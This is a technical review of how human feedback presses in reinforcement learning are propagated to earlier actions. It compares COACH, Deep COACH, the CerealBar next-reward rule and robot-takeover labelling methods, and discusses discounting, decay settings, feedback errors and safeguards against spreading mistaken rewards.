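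They used the left-or-right example to argue that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy. If γ is 0.3, right is worth 10 and left only 7. COACH has no discount factor, so by their account it behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because COACH's decay, λ, can replace the discount factor in this example. With λ = 0.3, the first step to the left would receive 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7, and COACH would correctly go right.

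A decaying trace cannot replace the factor γᵗ, which gives less weight to later events in an episode. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, showed that without this factor the update need not be the gradient of any function, so the agent may not be improving any consistent objective. In one task they constructed, the agent's policy approached a total reward of −99 when +99 was available. The standard implementations of all eight widely used algorithms they reviewed also leave out the factor, so COACH shares this weakness with much of modern reinforcement learning.

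A more serious limit for propagation is that the E-COACH proofs assume consistent feedback at every step, which CerealBar leaders did not provide. If they had been silent at random, and equally often for every kind of action, the average feedback would have shrunk by a constant factor and the best policy would have stayed the same. But silence usually depends on what the agent has done, and the missing payoffs change the return. When a trainer stops praising an action that the agent has mastered, an algorithm that codes a right action as 1 and silence as 0 will treat the action as wrong. If a trainer who means feedback as advantages responds only to mistakes, later feedback no longer averages zero, and in the 80% example it averages −0.96.

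### How far ahead to look when a person gives the rewards

A reward that comes k steps after an action is weighted by γᵏ, so the discount factor also determines how far back the reward reaches. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that researchers had discounted human rewards much more steeply than programmed ones. With programmed rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9. Earlier projects with human trainers had used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, and TAMER in effect uses 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 0.134 of its value. At γ = 0.7, a reward eight steps after an action has a weight of about 0.06, whereas the next-reward rule gives it full weight at the same distance.

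Knox and Stone attributed the steep discounting to people's tendency to give more praise than blame. In two earlier experiments with TAMER, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total. These 45 included eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. If a task ends when the agent reaches a goal, the praise ends too. An agent that discounts future reward only slightly may therefore avoid the goal and repeat a loop of actions that earns more praise than blame, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit.

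Suppose an agent is one step from the goal, and the trainer gives 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. Finishing earns a return of 1, while stepping away and back forever earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a discounted return of about 50 at γ = 0.99. The E-COACH proof for labels does not cover this case, because it assumes that an agent doing everything right keeps receiving labels indefinitely.

Designers who write their own extra rewards can avoid such loops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classic guarantee that extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged if each is the discounted difference in a fixed score between one situation and the next. A person's praise is not guaranteed to follow this formula, and it may also change during training.

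Knox and Stone first tested the problem with models of 19 people's feedback from the original TAMER car task. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. But these people had trained an agent that maximized only immediate reward, and they may have adapted their feedback to it. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained a robot on a 30-cell grid, and the robot used the discount factor being tested during training. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a positive circuit.

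The trainers in the second experiment seemed to adapt. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most of them gave more blame than praise, and a trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. How people use the keys therefore depends partly on how the agent responds.

Steep discounting was unnecessary when the task did not end at the goal. Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment but sent the robot back to the start each time it reached the goal, so it could keep receiving praise. The group with γ = 0.99 now had the highest rate of full success. Of its 19 successfully trained agents, 18 could also reach the goal from each of ten cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while no agent trained with γ below 0.9 did. These agents had apparently learned where the goal was as well as which steps to take. The result depended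 on recalculating the value of every cell many times per step, and a less thorough method did significantly worse.

A CerealBar agent trained to maximize its total future praise might learn to keep walking and never choose STOP. Suhr and Artzi's training on immediate rewards avoids this problem.

### Tests for finding which reading fits

Designers can test what users mean by their feedback before choosing a propagation rule. Some of these tests need a scripted agent, whose behaviour the designer controls.

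The designer can show users a route that returns to its starting point and add up the feedback they give along it, as Ho and colleagues did. If the total is clearly positive, the agent should not treat the feedback as payoffs to maximise.

Repeating the virtual-dog experiment would test whether users give the same action different feedback depending on how the agent behaved before. If their feedback changes from "bad" to "good" when the agent's earlier behaviour was worse, they are at least partly judging improvement, and their later feedback is weak evidence about earlier actions.

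**Does praise fade once the agent has learned?** In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. Their praise for correct steps declined but stayed positive even when the dog made no mistakes, which suggests a mixture of advantages and labels. The CerealBar leaders' praise did not fade, which points more towards labels, although their incentive to keep responding may also explain it. Praise can also fade because people get tired. To check for this, it helps to make the agent err again on purpose and see whether praise returns when it recovers.

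To find out which actions a feedback press refers to, a designer can replay the last few seconds before a sample of presses and ask users to mark where the behaviour they were judging began. If they mostly mark one action, propagating the feedback to earlier actions is a guess. If they mark several, the usual length of the marked span is a reasonable horizon for propagation. The designer can also ask users why they gave no feedback earlier, since "I couldn't tell yet" supports propagation much better than "I was busy with my own move".

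What people mean by their feedback may change during training. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) studied 104 pairs of people, in which one person taught the other through written messages. Teachers began by correcting specific behaviour and moved towards general evaluation as the learners' scores improved. If people use feedback buttons in a similar way, a test of what they mean in the first hour may not hold for the tenth, so designers should repeat it. Where users often switch between judging one step and judging a whole errand, a separate button for the errand would remove the need to infer which one they are judging.

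## Rules for propagating a reward to earlier actions

When a press is evidence about earlier actions, a designer still has to decide how far back to propagate it, how much weight to give each action, and what to do when two presses reach the same action. The CerealBar agent, COACH and Deep COACH make these choices differently, and the ten-action example shows how much the choices matter. In that example, the leader pressed "good" on action 4 and "bad" on action 9, and the follower's only mistakes were actions 8 and 9.

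### The next-reward rule

Suhr and Artzi apply their rule after a round of games, once they have matched each press to an action. For every action without a direct reward, the procedure is:

1. Look through the next eight actions in the same instruction, starting with the nearest.
2. Copy the first direct reward, at full value.
3. If there is none, leave the action out of the training data.

Only direct rewards count in step 2. If propagated rewards counted too, a reward could pass from action to action indefinitely, regardless of the horizon. A few exceptions, such as a "bad" on STOP, also block the copying.

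In the example, only action 10 is left without a reward, because no action follows it. Coverage rises from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10, but the reward error rate also rises, from zero to one in three, because the "bad" rewards copied to actions 5, 6 and 7 are wrong. The other copied "bad" reward and all of the copied praise are correct.

Real CerealBar data suits the rule better, because leaders gave feedback on most actions and it was usually positive. Earlier feedback will often stop the copying well before the eight-action limit. The limit is also nearly as long as the average instruction, which took 8.5 actions in the 2019 games.

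A longer horizon would therefore add little. If leaders had commented on a random 63.1% of actions, instructions of that length would have ended with about 0.6 unrewarded actions on average. The rule would have filled almost every other gap, raising coverage to about 93%, but actual coverage was 82.2%. The exceptions explain some of the difference, but unrewarded actions probably also came in long runs, including whole instructions without feedback. No horizon can fill those instructions, because they contain no later reward to copy.

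### COACH's continuous trace

MacGlashan and colleagues used a version of their algorithm called Real-time COACH on their robot. It keeps two eligibility traces, one with λ = 0.95 and one with λ = 0.9999, and updates both every 33 milliseconds:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(aₜ₋₆ | sₜ₋₆)

θ ← θ + αfe

The subscript t − 6 corrects for response delay, and f is the feedback that arrived during the current step. Usually f is zero, so the policy stays the same while the traces accumulate new actions and decay. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The +1 and −1 buttons used the trace with λ = 0.95, and the +4 button used the other trace.

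An action's share in a trace halves after ln 0.5 / ln λ steps. This half-life is 13.5 steps, or about 0.45 seconds, for λ = 0.95, and 6,931 steps, or about 3.8 minutes, for λ = 0.9999.

Suppose the ten actions were ten steps of this robot and both presses used the faster trace. The trace does not restart when feedback arrives, so the "bad" on action 9 would count against every action back to the first. Its weight at action 4 would be 0.77, which would cancel most of the praise there and leave +0.23.

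The slower trace let the robot learn from a single +4 given after the ball had lured it to the cylinder. On the way, both objects were in the camera's view, and the policy depended on image features of both. Each step added to the trace a change that would make the robot's latest movement more likely in a similar view that included the cylinder. The +4 then applied all of these changes together, so the robot later approached the cylinder even without the ball.

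TAMER could not credit much earlier actions, because MacGlashan and colleagues had it divide each reward among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before, a window of about 18 steps. If the approach took more than a second, a reward given on arrival would not have reached the turn that began it.

MacGlashan and colleagues trained each behaviour in under two minutes, so with such a long half-life, an action from the start of a session would still have had about 70% of its weight at the end. The +4 must therefore have reinforced some early errors along with the approach. This did no visible harm, presumably because good steps outnumbered bad ones by then. A −1 sent through the same trace would have discouraged nearly everything the robot had just learned. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many attempts the luring took. The demonstration shows that a very long trace can work, but because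 one of them was the trainer, it doesn't show that an ordinary user would know when to use one.

### Deep COACH's windows

Arumugam and colleagues replaced the continuous trace with many short ones:

1. Record actions until the trainer gives a signal.
2. Keep at most ten actions, ending with the one the signal was about. Store them as a window together with the signal, and start a new window.
3. At every step, draw 16 stored windows at random. Compute a trace for each with λ = 0.35, multiply it by that window's signal, and change the policy by the average.

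With λ = 0.35, an action one step back gets 35% of the full weight, one two steps back gets 12%, and one three steps back gets about 4%. The oldest action in a full window gets less than 0.01%, so the ten-step limit has almost no effect at this setting.

In the example, actions 1 to 4 form one window and actions 5 to 9 another. Action 8 gets −0.35 and action 7 gets −0.12, while actions 5 and 6 get almost no blame. Action 4 keeps its full praise because the "bad" applies to a different window. Action 10 stays in an unfinished window until the trainer's next press.

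Storing the windows lets a single press train the policy many times, which is valuable when presses are scarce. Because the policy may have changed since the agent acted, Deep COACH multiplies each action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent chose it. An action that the agent is now half as likely to choose counts half as much. Deep COACH also recalculates the direction of each change using the current policy, whereas the slow trace in Real-time COACH can hold directions that are minutes out of date.

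To test Deep COACH, two of its authors trained agents in Minecraft, using fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task. In one task, the agent had to find a gold block within 200 steps. Over five trials, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach it consistently after a few episodes, while the original COACH still failed in some. In the other task, the agent had to walk clockwise around the edge of the room. Over three trials, Deep COACH learned a regular patrol, Deep TAMER stopped frequently, and COACH showed little regularity.

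These tests provide little evidence about the windows themselves. The original COACH used the same λ but had a simpler policy and no stored experience, and Arumugam and colleagues report no run of Deep COACH without a trace. They also warned that a window may contain behaviour the trainer did not mean to judge. Partly for this reason, they gave the policy a bonus for staying close to random, so that a few more presses could reverse the effect of a misleading one.

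### How the three rules differ

The table shows the credit that each rule gives in the example. Real-time COACH uses its faster trace.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In truth | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Next-reward rule | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | none |
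| Real-time COACH | +0.19 | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.23 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1 | none |
| Deep COACH | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.35 | +1 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.35 | −1 | none |

All three rules give actions 5, 6 and 7 the wrong sign, so the rules have the same reward error rate, but the errors differ in size. Under the next-reward rule, the undeserved blame on these three actions totals 3, compared with a deserved 1 for action 8. Under Deep COACH, it totals 0.18, compared with 0.35 for action 8. But Deep COACH's decay also shrinks the correct praise for actions 1 to 3, which totals 0.52, compared with 3 under the next-reward rule.

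| | Next-reward rule | Real-time COACH | Deep COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay per step | None for eight steps, then nothing | 5%, or 0.01% after +4 | 65% |
| Credit from several signals | Nearest signal only | Added together | Nearest signal only |
| Stops at an earlier signal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training | In batches, after each round | Live, using each signal once | Live, reusing stored windows |

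Stopping propagation at an earlier signal makes sense when each press is a separate verdict. A leader who praised action 4 is probably not judging that action when pressing "bad" five actions later. Adding the signals makes more sense if they are payoffs.

The next-reward rule depends on what happens after an action, so it suits batch training. A live version would have to hold each unrewarded action back for up to eight steps before training on it. Batch training also lets a researcher recompute every reward from the recorded presses and train again if the horizon turns out to be too long. In live training, a press has already changed the agent, and the trainer's later feedback responds to that changed agent. However, live training lets the trainer see the effect immediately, and Arumugam and colleagues thought that trainers would otherwise become frustrated.

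### Choosing a horizon and a decay

The right horizon depends on how long an action lasts and how long a mistake takes to become visible. Let Δ be the length of an action in seconds and v the time from a mistake to the moment when an attentive person can see it. After correcting for response delay, a reasonable starting point is

horizon ≈ v / Δ

For a trace, the designer can choose a half-life of h seconds and calculate

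λ = 2^(−Δ/h)

If a wrong turn takes two seconds to become obvious, v and h might both be 2. The resulting settings depend heavily on the agent's speed. The last row uses the 0.7-second actions from the earlier timing example.

| Length of an action | Horizon | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033 s (COACH robot) | 61 actions | 0.989 |
| 0.25 s (four actions per second) | 8 actions | 0.917 |
| 0.7 s | 3 actions | 0.785 |

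Copying λ from one system to another without converting it is therefore a mistake. The COACH robot's value of 0.95 would give a half-life of 3.4 seconds in an agent that acts four times a second, and 9.5 seconds in one with 0.7-second actions. An agent with 0.7-second actions would need λ ≈ 0.34 to match the robot's half-life of 0.45 seconds, which is very close to the value Deep COACH uses.

Suhr and Artzi's horizon of eight actions covers 5.6 seconds, at 0.7 seconds per action. That is a long time for a leader to take to notice one wrong turn, but it is reasonable if leaders often wait to see which card the follower is heading for.

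Some mistakes take longer to show than others. A follower that walks past its target is visibly wrong within a step or so, while a turn in the wrong direction may look harmless for several steps. A short horizon misses mistakes that take long to show, but when a mistake shows quickly, a long horizon also blames earlier actions that were fine. A designer could set different horizons for different actions, such as a longer one for turns than for steps forward, but this would need data on how long each kind of mistake stays hidden.

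### When the cause lies well before the press

An exponential trace always gives the most weight to the latest action, whatever the value of λ. If a press is about an action from two seconds ago, every action since then gets more credit than that one. Lowering λ reduces the credit for that action too, and raising λ gives more credit to the actions before it.

Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, studied this problem in models of learning in the brain, where an error signal may arrive long after the activity that caused it. Their solution is a chain of n decaying records, each of which feeds the next. An event enters the first record and takes time to work its way to the last, so its weight rises, reaches a peak and then falls. For an event t seconds ago, the weight is proportional to

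tⁿ⁻¹ e^(−αt), with α = (n − 1)/T

where T is the delay at which the weight peaks. A single record gives an ordinary exponential trace, for which α has to come from elsewhere. Adding records makes the peak narrower. Its standard deviation is √n × T/(n − 1), which is about 1.4T for two records and 0.35T for ten.

Suppose CerealBar mistakes usually became visible one action later. With six records and a peak one action back, the "bad" on action 9 would give full blame to action 8, 22% of that to action 7 and 1% to action 6. This is much closer to the truth than any of the three rules. But action 9 itself would get no blame, although the leader pressed "bad" on it. A designer would have to keep the direct reward and use these weights only for propagation.

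Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues tested their cascades by delaying the error signal while networks learned to recognise images, with a new image every 0.2 seconds. On handwritten digits, an ordinary trace worked well up to a delay of two seconds, or ten images, but failed at four seconds. Longer cascades kept accuracy high at delays of up to ten seconds. On a harder set of colour photographs, the ordinary trace lost accuracy at every delay tested. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, even the best cascade performed only half as well as a perfect memory at the shortest delay. The researchers suspect that precise credit matters more when successive events depend on each other, as an agent's actions do.

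They also set T to the true delay, which was constant. People's waiting times vary, so a narrow peak would often fall on the wrong action. A computer program doesn't need the chain itself, since it can store the last few hundred actions and weight them in any way. For human feedback, the shape of the weights is the useful part of the idea. If people in a replay test usually press three actions after the mistake, the third action back should get the most propagated credit.

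### Labelling the steps before a human takes over a robot

A supervisor who takes the controls from a robot similarly signals that something was going wrong, but not when it began. Researchers have to decide how many of the robot's preceding actions to count as bad, and the simplest rule is to count a fixed number.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, used the supervisor's reaction time to decide how many actions before a human takeover to ignore. Their operator took about two seconds to respond to bad behaviour, or roughly 15 robot actions. Their system, Sirius, learns by imitating recorded actions, each with a weight. It gives the 15 actions before each takeover a weight of zero, and raises the weight of the human's corrections until they make up half of the training data.

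Sirius therefore ignores these actions instead of penalizing them, so any good ones among them are only lost as examples. In the ten-action example, if each action takes 0.7 seconds, a takeover after action 9 would remove about three actions (7 to 9), of which only action 7 was right. When Liu and colleagues treated the actions before a takeover like any other robot data, performance fell in their simulated tasks. However, each task had only one operator, and a horizon based on that person's reaction time may not suit others.

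*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) relabels the K actions before a takeover as undesirable and trains on that label. This is similar to the next-reward rule with K as the horizon, and it carries the same risk that Zhu and colleagues found with their fixed 30 steps. One reason no fixed number fits, identified in *MILE* (2025), is that a person may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control.

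Reinforcement learning can infer the horizon from many runs. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives −1 to the single action before a takeover and 0 to every other action. The robot then learns to estimate the discounted sum of future rewards from each situation. If a takeover regularly follows a turn five steps later, the estimate for that turn falls. If an action preceded one takeover by chance, later runs without a takeover raise its estimate again. The next-reward rule sets each label from a single run, so later runs don't correct the label itself.

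With a real operator, this method learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, or 20 minutes. It also unfolded cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. In simulation, the average score for turning a pen with a robot hand was 78 when a simulated supervisor took over in response to poor actions, and 35 when it took over at random. That supervisor had no reaction time, so the simulations don't show how well the method works when takeovers come late. Luo and colleagues tested real human timing only on the peg and the cloth.

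Passing rewards back can also credit actions that nobody meant to reward. Suppose the robot makes a mistake, the human rescues it, and the task succeeds. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) shows that ordinary training then passes the success back through the whole run, including the actions that made the rescue necessary. It uses a small model of task progress to locate where the bad stretch began, instead of assuming a fixed length. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) uses a stricter rule, giving credit or blame for the outcome only to the robot's actions after the last takeover. The actions before the takeover led to the rescue, and it would also be wrong to blame the human's corrections for a later failure.

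Other recent work blocks propagation. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a model to predict human takeovers and uses the prediction to adjust the policy directly in each situation. It does not use the prediction as a reward, because the model's errors would then spread through every value estimate. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people take over when the robot's progress stalls and that their corrections are often suboptimal. It gives the corrections a bonus as promising actions to try, but keeps the bonus from spreading to situations in which nobody intervened.

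*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) does not use a horizon. While the human is in control, the robot's policy keeps predicting actions without carrying them out. Each prediction is treated as a bad example and paired with the actions the robot actually carried out next, unless the operator accepts the prediction when handing back control. Both sides of the comparison start from the same moment, so there is no need to guess which earlier actions were at fault.

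### Crediting earlier turns of a conversation

An agent built on a language model may search a database, call several tools and write a message before the user replies. The reply often shows whether this work went well. For example, a user who asks the same question again is giving implicit negative feedback.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the user's reply to credit everything the agent did since the user's previous message. This resembles the next-reward rule, but the boundaries are much clearer than in CerealBar. The reply is the user's first chance to respond to that work, so it is natural to judge the work as a unit. The method, FACA, combines this credit with a reward for completing the task, so that pleasing the user can't substitute for completing it.

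FACA raised the average performance of models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters across nine domains of the τ family of tests, which evaluate agents that talk to users. The gains were concentrated in a telecom domain where replies contained a lot of feedback, and performance fell in some other domains. The method depends on replies that are informative and concern the preceding work. The users in these tests were simulated, and real people may be vaguer or change the subject.

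Credit can also extend over several replies. *UserRL* (2025) compares giving every turn the same reward with giving each turn the discounted sum of its own and later rewards. The discounted sum gives an early question credit for a later answer it made possible, whereas equal rewards give both turns the same credit regardless of what each contributed.

*ProCredit* (2026) quantifies a side effect of discounting by turn. Inserting a turn that changes nothing moves all later rewards one turn further from the turns before it. At γ = 0.95, this reduces those rewards' contribution to the earlier turns by 5%, even if the extra turn was a sensible check. For example, if each piece of progress is worth 1, an agent that makes progress at turns 2, 5 and 8 gets a credit of 2.46 for its first turn, while an agent that makes the same progress at turns 4, 10 and 16 gets 1.95.

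This penalty encourages agents to take fewer turns. *ProCredit* reports that easy tasks can't be shortened much, and that success on medium and hard tasks falls without the extra turns they need. The same applies to any trace that decays by step. If a CerealBar follower took two harmless extra steps after a wrong turn, the turn would receive less blame under a decaying trace but the same blame under the next-reward rule, as long as it was still within eight steps of the reward.

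### Success credit in KPHarness

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *KPHarness*, use discounted credit to choose between recovery strategies for an agent in Minecraft. The model that controls the agent stays fixed. When the agent gets stuck, the surrounding software, called a harness, tries an action to find out what is wrong and then selects a recovery strategy. Each choice gets an immediate score for the progress that follows. If the agent completes the task, each choice also gets

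R × γᵈ

where R = 1, γ = 0.8 and d is the choice's distance from the end. The harness adds these scores to its records and favours strategies that have done well in similar situations.

In one task, the agent had to collect sand but got stuck. At turn 23 the harness chose to back up and turn, and at turn 24 it chose to find the target again and centre it. The agent finished at turn 29. The two choices received credits of 0.8 and 1.0, which correspond to distances of one and zero. Measured in turns, the distances would have been six and five, and the credits only 0.26 and 0.33. The harness evidently counted recovery choices instead of turns here, which avoids penalising a strategy for the routine actions that follow it.

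Failed attempts receive no delayed credit, positive or negative, although a failed recovery lowers the immediate score. In the ten-action example, propagating only praise would give correct rewards to actions 1 to 3 and leave actions 5 to 8 without a reward. Coverage would be 5 in 10 with no errors, but the wrong turn at action 8 would go unpunished.

KPHarness completed 70 of 149 tasks, compared with 39 for the agent alone and 63 for a version that searched for recovery strategies but did not learn from its probes. On 60 new tasks, with all learning switched off, it completed 15, compared with 8 for the agent alone and 7 for the other version. Chen and colleagues did not test the delayed credit separately, so the gain may come from other parts of the system. They describe the credit as a heuristic that may not identify what each choice contributed. A strategy chosen just before success gets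 full credit even if the agent would have succeeded without it.

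## Keeping mistaken feedback from spreading

Propagation copies wrong rewards as readily as right ones. If a CerealBar leader mistakenly presses "bad" on an action after eight correct ones that had no feedback, the next-reward rule gives all nine actions a −1. Accurate presses can also do damage when they spread, as when the "bad" on action 9 reached actions 5, 6 and 7 in the ten-action example.

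### How far one mistake travels

A mistake travels further when the person gives feedback rarely. Suppose a share q of actions has no direct reward, and these actions are scattered at random. The next-reward rule then copies each direct reward to an average of

q + q² + … + q⁸

earlier actions, or slightly fewer near the start of an instruction. For a user who comments on 30% of actions the average is 2.2, and for one who comments on 10% it is 5.1. In CerealBar it was only about 0.3, since propagation added 19.1 percentage points of coverage to the 63.1% that leaders had supplied directly. The CerealBar results are therefore weak evidence about users who seldom press a button.

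The harm also depends on which button the person presses by mistake. In the ten-action example, one wrong press could have made things much worse or, by a simple count, slightly better.

| Leader's presses | Actions with a wrong reward | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" on 4, "bad" on 9 (both accurate) | 5, 6, 7 | 3 of 9 |
| "Good" on 4, "good" on 9 by mistake | 8, 9 | 2 of 9 |
| "Bad" on 4 by mistake, "bad" on 9 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 9 |

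Praise is usually safer to copy than blame, but the mistaken "good" on action 9 would still train the follower to turn away from the trees, and the data would contain no negative reward to discourage this.

### The safeguards in CerealBar

Suhr and Artzi block or discard feedback after a punished STOP, after a punished card selection and when the selected cards form an invalid set. They give only a general reason for the two card rules, to keep noisy feedback from propagating, and say they found the rules by identifying common feedback errors in the data. They give no reason for the STOP rule. Readers have to infer the specific reasons from how the game works.

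When a leader punishes STOP, the procedure keeps the −1 on that action but doesn't copy it to earlier ones, probably because stopping too early is a separate mistake. Suppose the leader asks for two cards, and the follower walks correctly to the first, picks it up and stops. Only the STOP is wrong. Because STOP always comes last and instructions average about eight actions, copying the −1 could punish the whole walk. The procedure does copy a "good" on STOP, which usually means that the follower has done what the leader asked.

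The STOP exception keeps some accurate negative feedback from reaching earlier actions. If the follower walks to the wrong card and stops there, a leader who waits until the end to press "bad" probably means the whole walk, but only STOP gets the −1. When leaders press only at the end of an instruction, the exception also skews the data toward positive rewards, because a success can produce nine positive rewards while a failure produces one negative reward.

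After a punished card selection, the procedure deletes all the actions that follow, presumably up to the end of the instruction. The punished action keeps its −1, which can still propagate backwards. In Suhr and colleagues' game, stepping on a card selects it, stepping on it again deselects it, and the pair scores only when the selected cards are exactly a valid set. One wrong card therefore makes the planned set invalid until someone deselects it. If the follower carries on to the card it was asked for, the leader might press "good" because it is obeying, or "bad" because the set is still invalid. If it turns back to deselect the wrong card, it departs from the instruction but helps the leader. Feedback on these actions depends heavily on the earlier mistake, which is probably why Suhr and Artzi discard even the rewards given directly to them.

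The procedure also deletes any action that produces an invalid set, whether the leader praised or punished it, and doesn't copy its reward. A set is invalid when the selected cards can't lead to a point, for example because two of them are red. This may be the leader's mistake, since a leader who forgets that one red card is already selected may ask for another, and a follower that obeys will then produce an invalid set. The game marks the invalid selection in red on the leader's screen only, and a leader who presses "bad" at that moment may be reacting to the marking instead of to whether the follower obeyed.

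Suhr and colleagues evidently expected leaders to make such mistakes, because their tutorial for human followers showed a leader correcting one. But the follower may also have stepped on the wrong card, in which case the "bad" was correct. The procedure can't tell these cases apart, so it uses neither. Suhr and Artzi don't specify whether an earlier unrewarded action may then receive a reward from feedback given after the invalid set. Stopping the search at the invalid set would be safer, because later feedback may concern the repair.

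None of these rules would have removed the three wrong rewards in the ten-action example. The rules detect feedback that follows a recognisable event in the game, but in that example the follower touched no cards and the leader did not punish STOP. The rewards were wrong because an accurate "bad" was propagated too far back, which leaves the rules no event to detect.

The rules also make no exception for reboots. Leaders had a button that stopped the follower and cleared its queued instructions, and each time they used it, the procedure added a "bad" to the end of the feedback. They used it on 15.2% of instructions in the first round and 8.7% in the last. Suhr and Artzi had told them to save it for when they expected a mistake that would be hard to correct, so the latest action may be marked bad because of a mistake the leader only expected. Copying that −1 to earlier actions makes sense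 if the follower had been going wrong for some time, but not if the leader stopped it just before its first mistake.

Suhr and Artzi do not report how much each safeguard contributed to keeping the reward error rate steady.

### Finding equivalent rules for another task

Suhr and Artzi say that their data and models are not designed for direct use outside CerealBar. The safeguards are also specific to CerealBar, since two of them refer to cards. A designer working on another task can reuse the method by watching recorded sessions with the feedback shown on screen and marking each reward that is wrong or would become wrong if copied. If many of the marked rewards follow the same kind of event, and the program can detect that event, the pattern may justify a rule. The designer should then test the rule on other sessions, because a rule written to fit a few observed errors will look good on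 them.

A household robot's equivalent of STOP would be announcing that a job is finished. If the robot drops a cup, the user's feedback for the next minute may be about the cup. If the user sends the robot to the wrong room, the mistake is the user's, as with a badly planned set. These parallels suggest where to look for mistaken feedback, but the right way to handle it may differ. If the robot usually announces that it has finished only after a long, misguided effort, blocking blame from spreading at that point would discard some of the most useful feedback.

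Rules can also become outdated as people change how they use the agent. Over the eleven rounds in CerealBar, the share of instructions naming several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. These instructions give the clearest examples of the agent walking correctly and then choosing STOP too early, so the STOP exception may have protected fewer correct actions by the end. Poorly written instructions could account for more than a third of the remaining missed-card errors, and none of the safeguards directly addresses such instructions.

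### Repeated training on the same mistake

A wrong reward does more damage if training uses it many times. Warnell and colleagues stored feedback so that Deep TAMER could learn from each action repeatedly. This gets more training out of sparse feedback, but it also repeats any mistake in matching feedback to actions. When Arumugam and colleagues ran Deep TAMER in Minecraft at four actions per second, each feedback press applied to about seven actions, and the overlap between presses made the agent loop between left and right turns. In some trials the agent also forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

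Deep COACH also reuses stored feedback, and its agent occasionally walked into the middle of the room after a few unhelpful updates. It almost always corrected itself after a few more updates. With only three trials, the comparison is merely suggestive.

The next-reward rule avoids such overlaps, but if a left turn and a right turn both lack feedback, they can still receive the same copied reward. Wrong rewards also stay in use in CerealBar because Suhr and Artzi train the agent from scratch after every round on all the data so far. A mistake from the first round therefore still influences the agent in the last round.

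Deep COACH's bonus for randomness makes misplaced credit easier to undo because it discourages the policy from becoming nearly certain of an action. If an agent has two possible actions and takes the more likely one, which has probability p, punishing that action changes the policy's preference between the two by an amount proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.45 at p = 0.55 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999, where the same punishment has 1/450 of the effect.

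Arumugam and colleagues saw the original COACH sometimes get stuck repeating a single action, no matter how much feedback it received. They suspected the cause was its simple policy, which mapped a very detailed input directly to a few actions. Whatever the cause, an agent that assigns a wrong action a probability close to 1 is very hard to correct with punishment.

### When people blame the wrong action

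In the cases so far, the person knew which action was wrong, even if the procedure did not identify it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) found evidence that people also misidentify the cause of a bad result. They had 26 people play six rounds of a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decided how many of five aircraft to send to attack or defend, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence.

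The timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack, and players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. After a bad game, however, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They did this much less after a good game (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and held aircraft back from the attack, without changing how they used their defenders.

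This is indirect evidence about feedback buttons, because the players were revising their own decisions, not training an agent. Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the scores in their data without proving that it was optimal, and they did not analyse the players' explanations. The players could also see a running score, so the results were not entirely delayed, but the players had no way to tell which decisions had produced the score.

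A CerealBar leader has an easier task, with one follower to watch and only a few seconds between an action and its consequences. But the case for propagation relies on people waiting before they judge. Waiting gives the leader more evidence that something went wrong, but also more actions to blame. If the leader picks the wrong one, the direct reward is wrong before propagation begins. Parakh and Feigh recommend interfaces that highlight what each decision contributed. An agent that works for several minutes between responses could, for example, show its main decisions before asking for feedback.

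### Standards that change during a session

People may also judge the same behaviour differently at different times. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed ratings from the 50 participants in the GUIDE study, using an image-recognition network to identify similar short clips of play. In the two maze games, similar clips often had very different ratings. Ji and Chen also picked out clips from one participant's sessions that looked almost identical but were at least 100 time steps apart. These also had very different ratings. The pattern was less obvious in the bowling game.

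Ji and Chen attribute the inconsistent ratings to people first praising an agent for exploring and later expecting it to head for the goal. This is plausible and fits the evidence that people judge an agent against its usual behaviour. But the maps show inconsistency more clearly than a gradual change in how people rate. Lapses of attention would scatter the ratings in the same way, and so would GUIDE's assumption that everyone's feedback has the same fixed delay.

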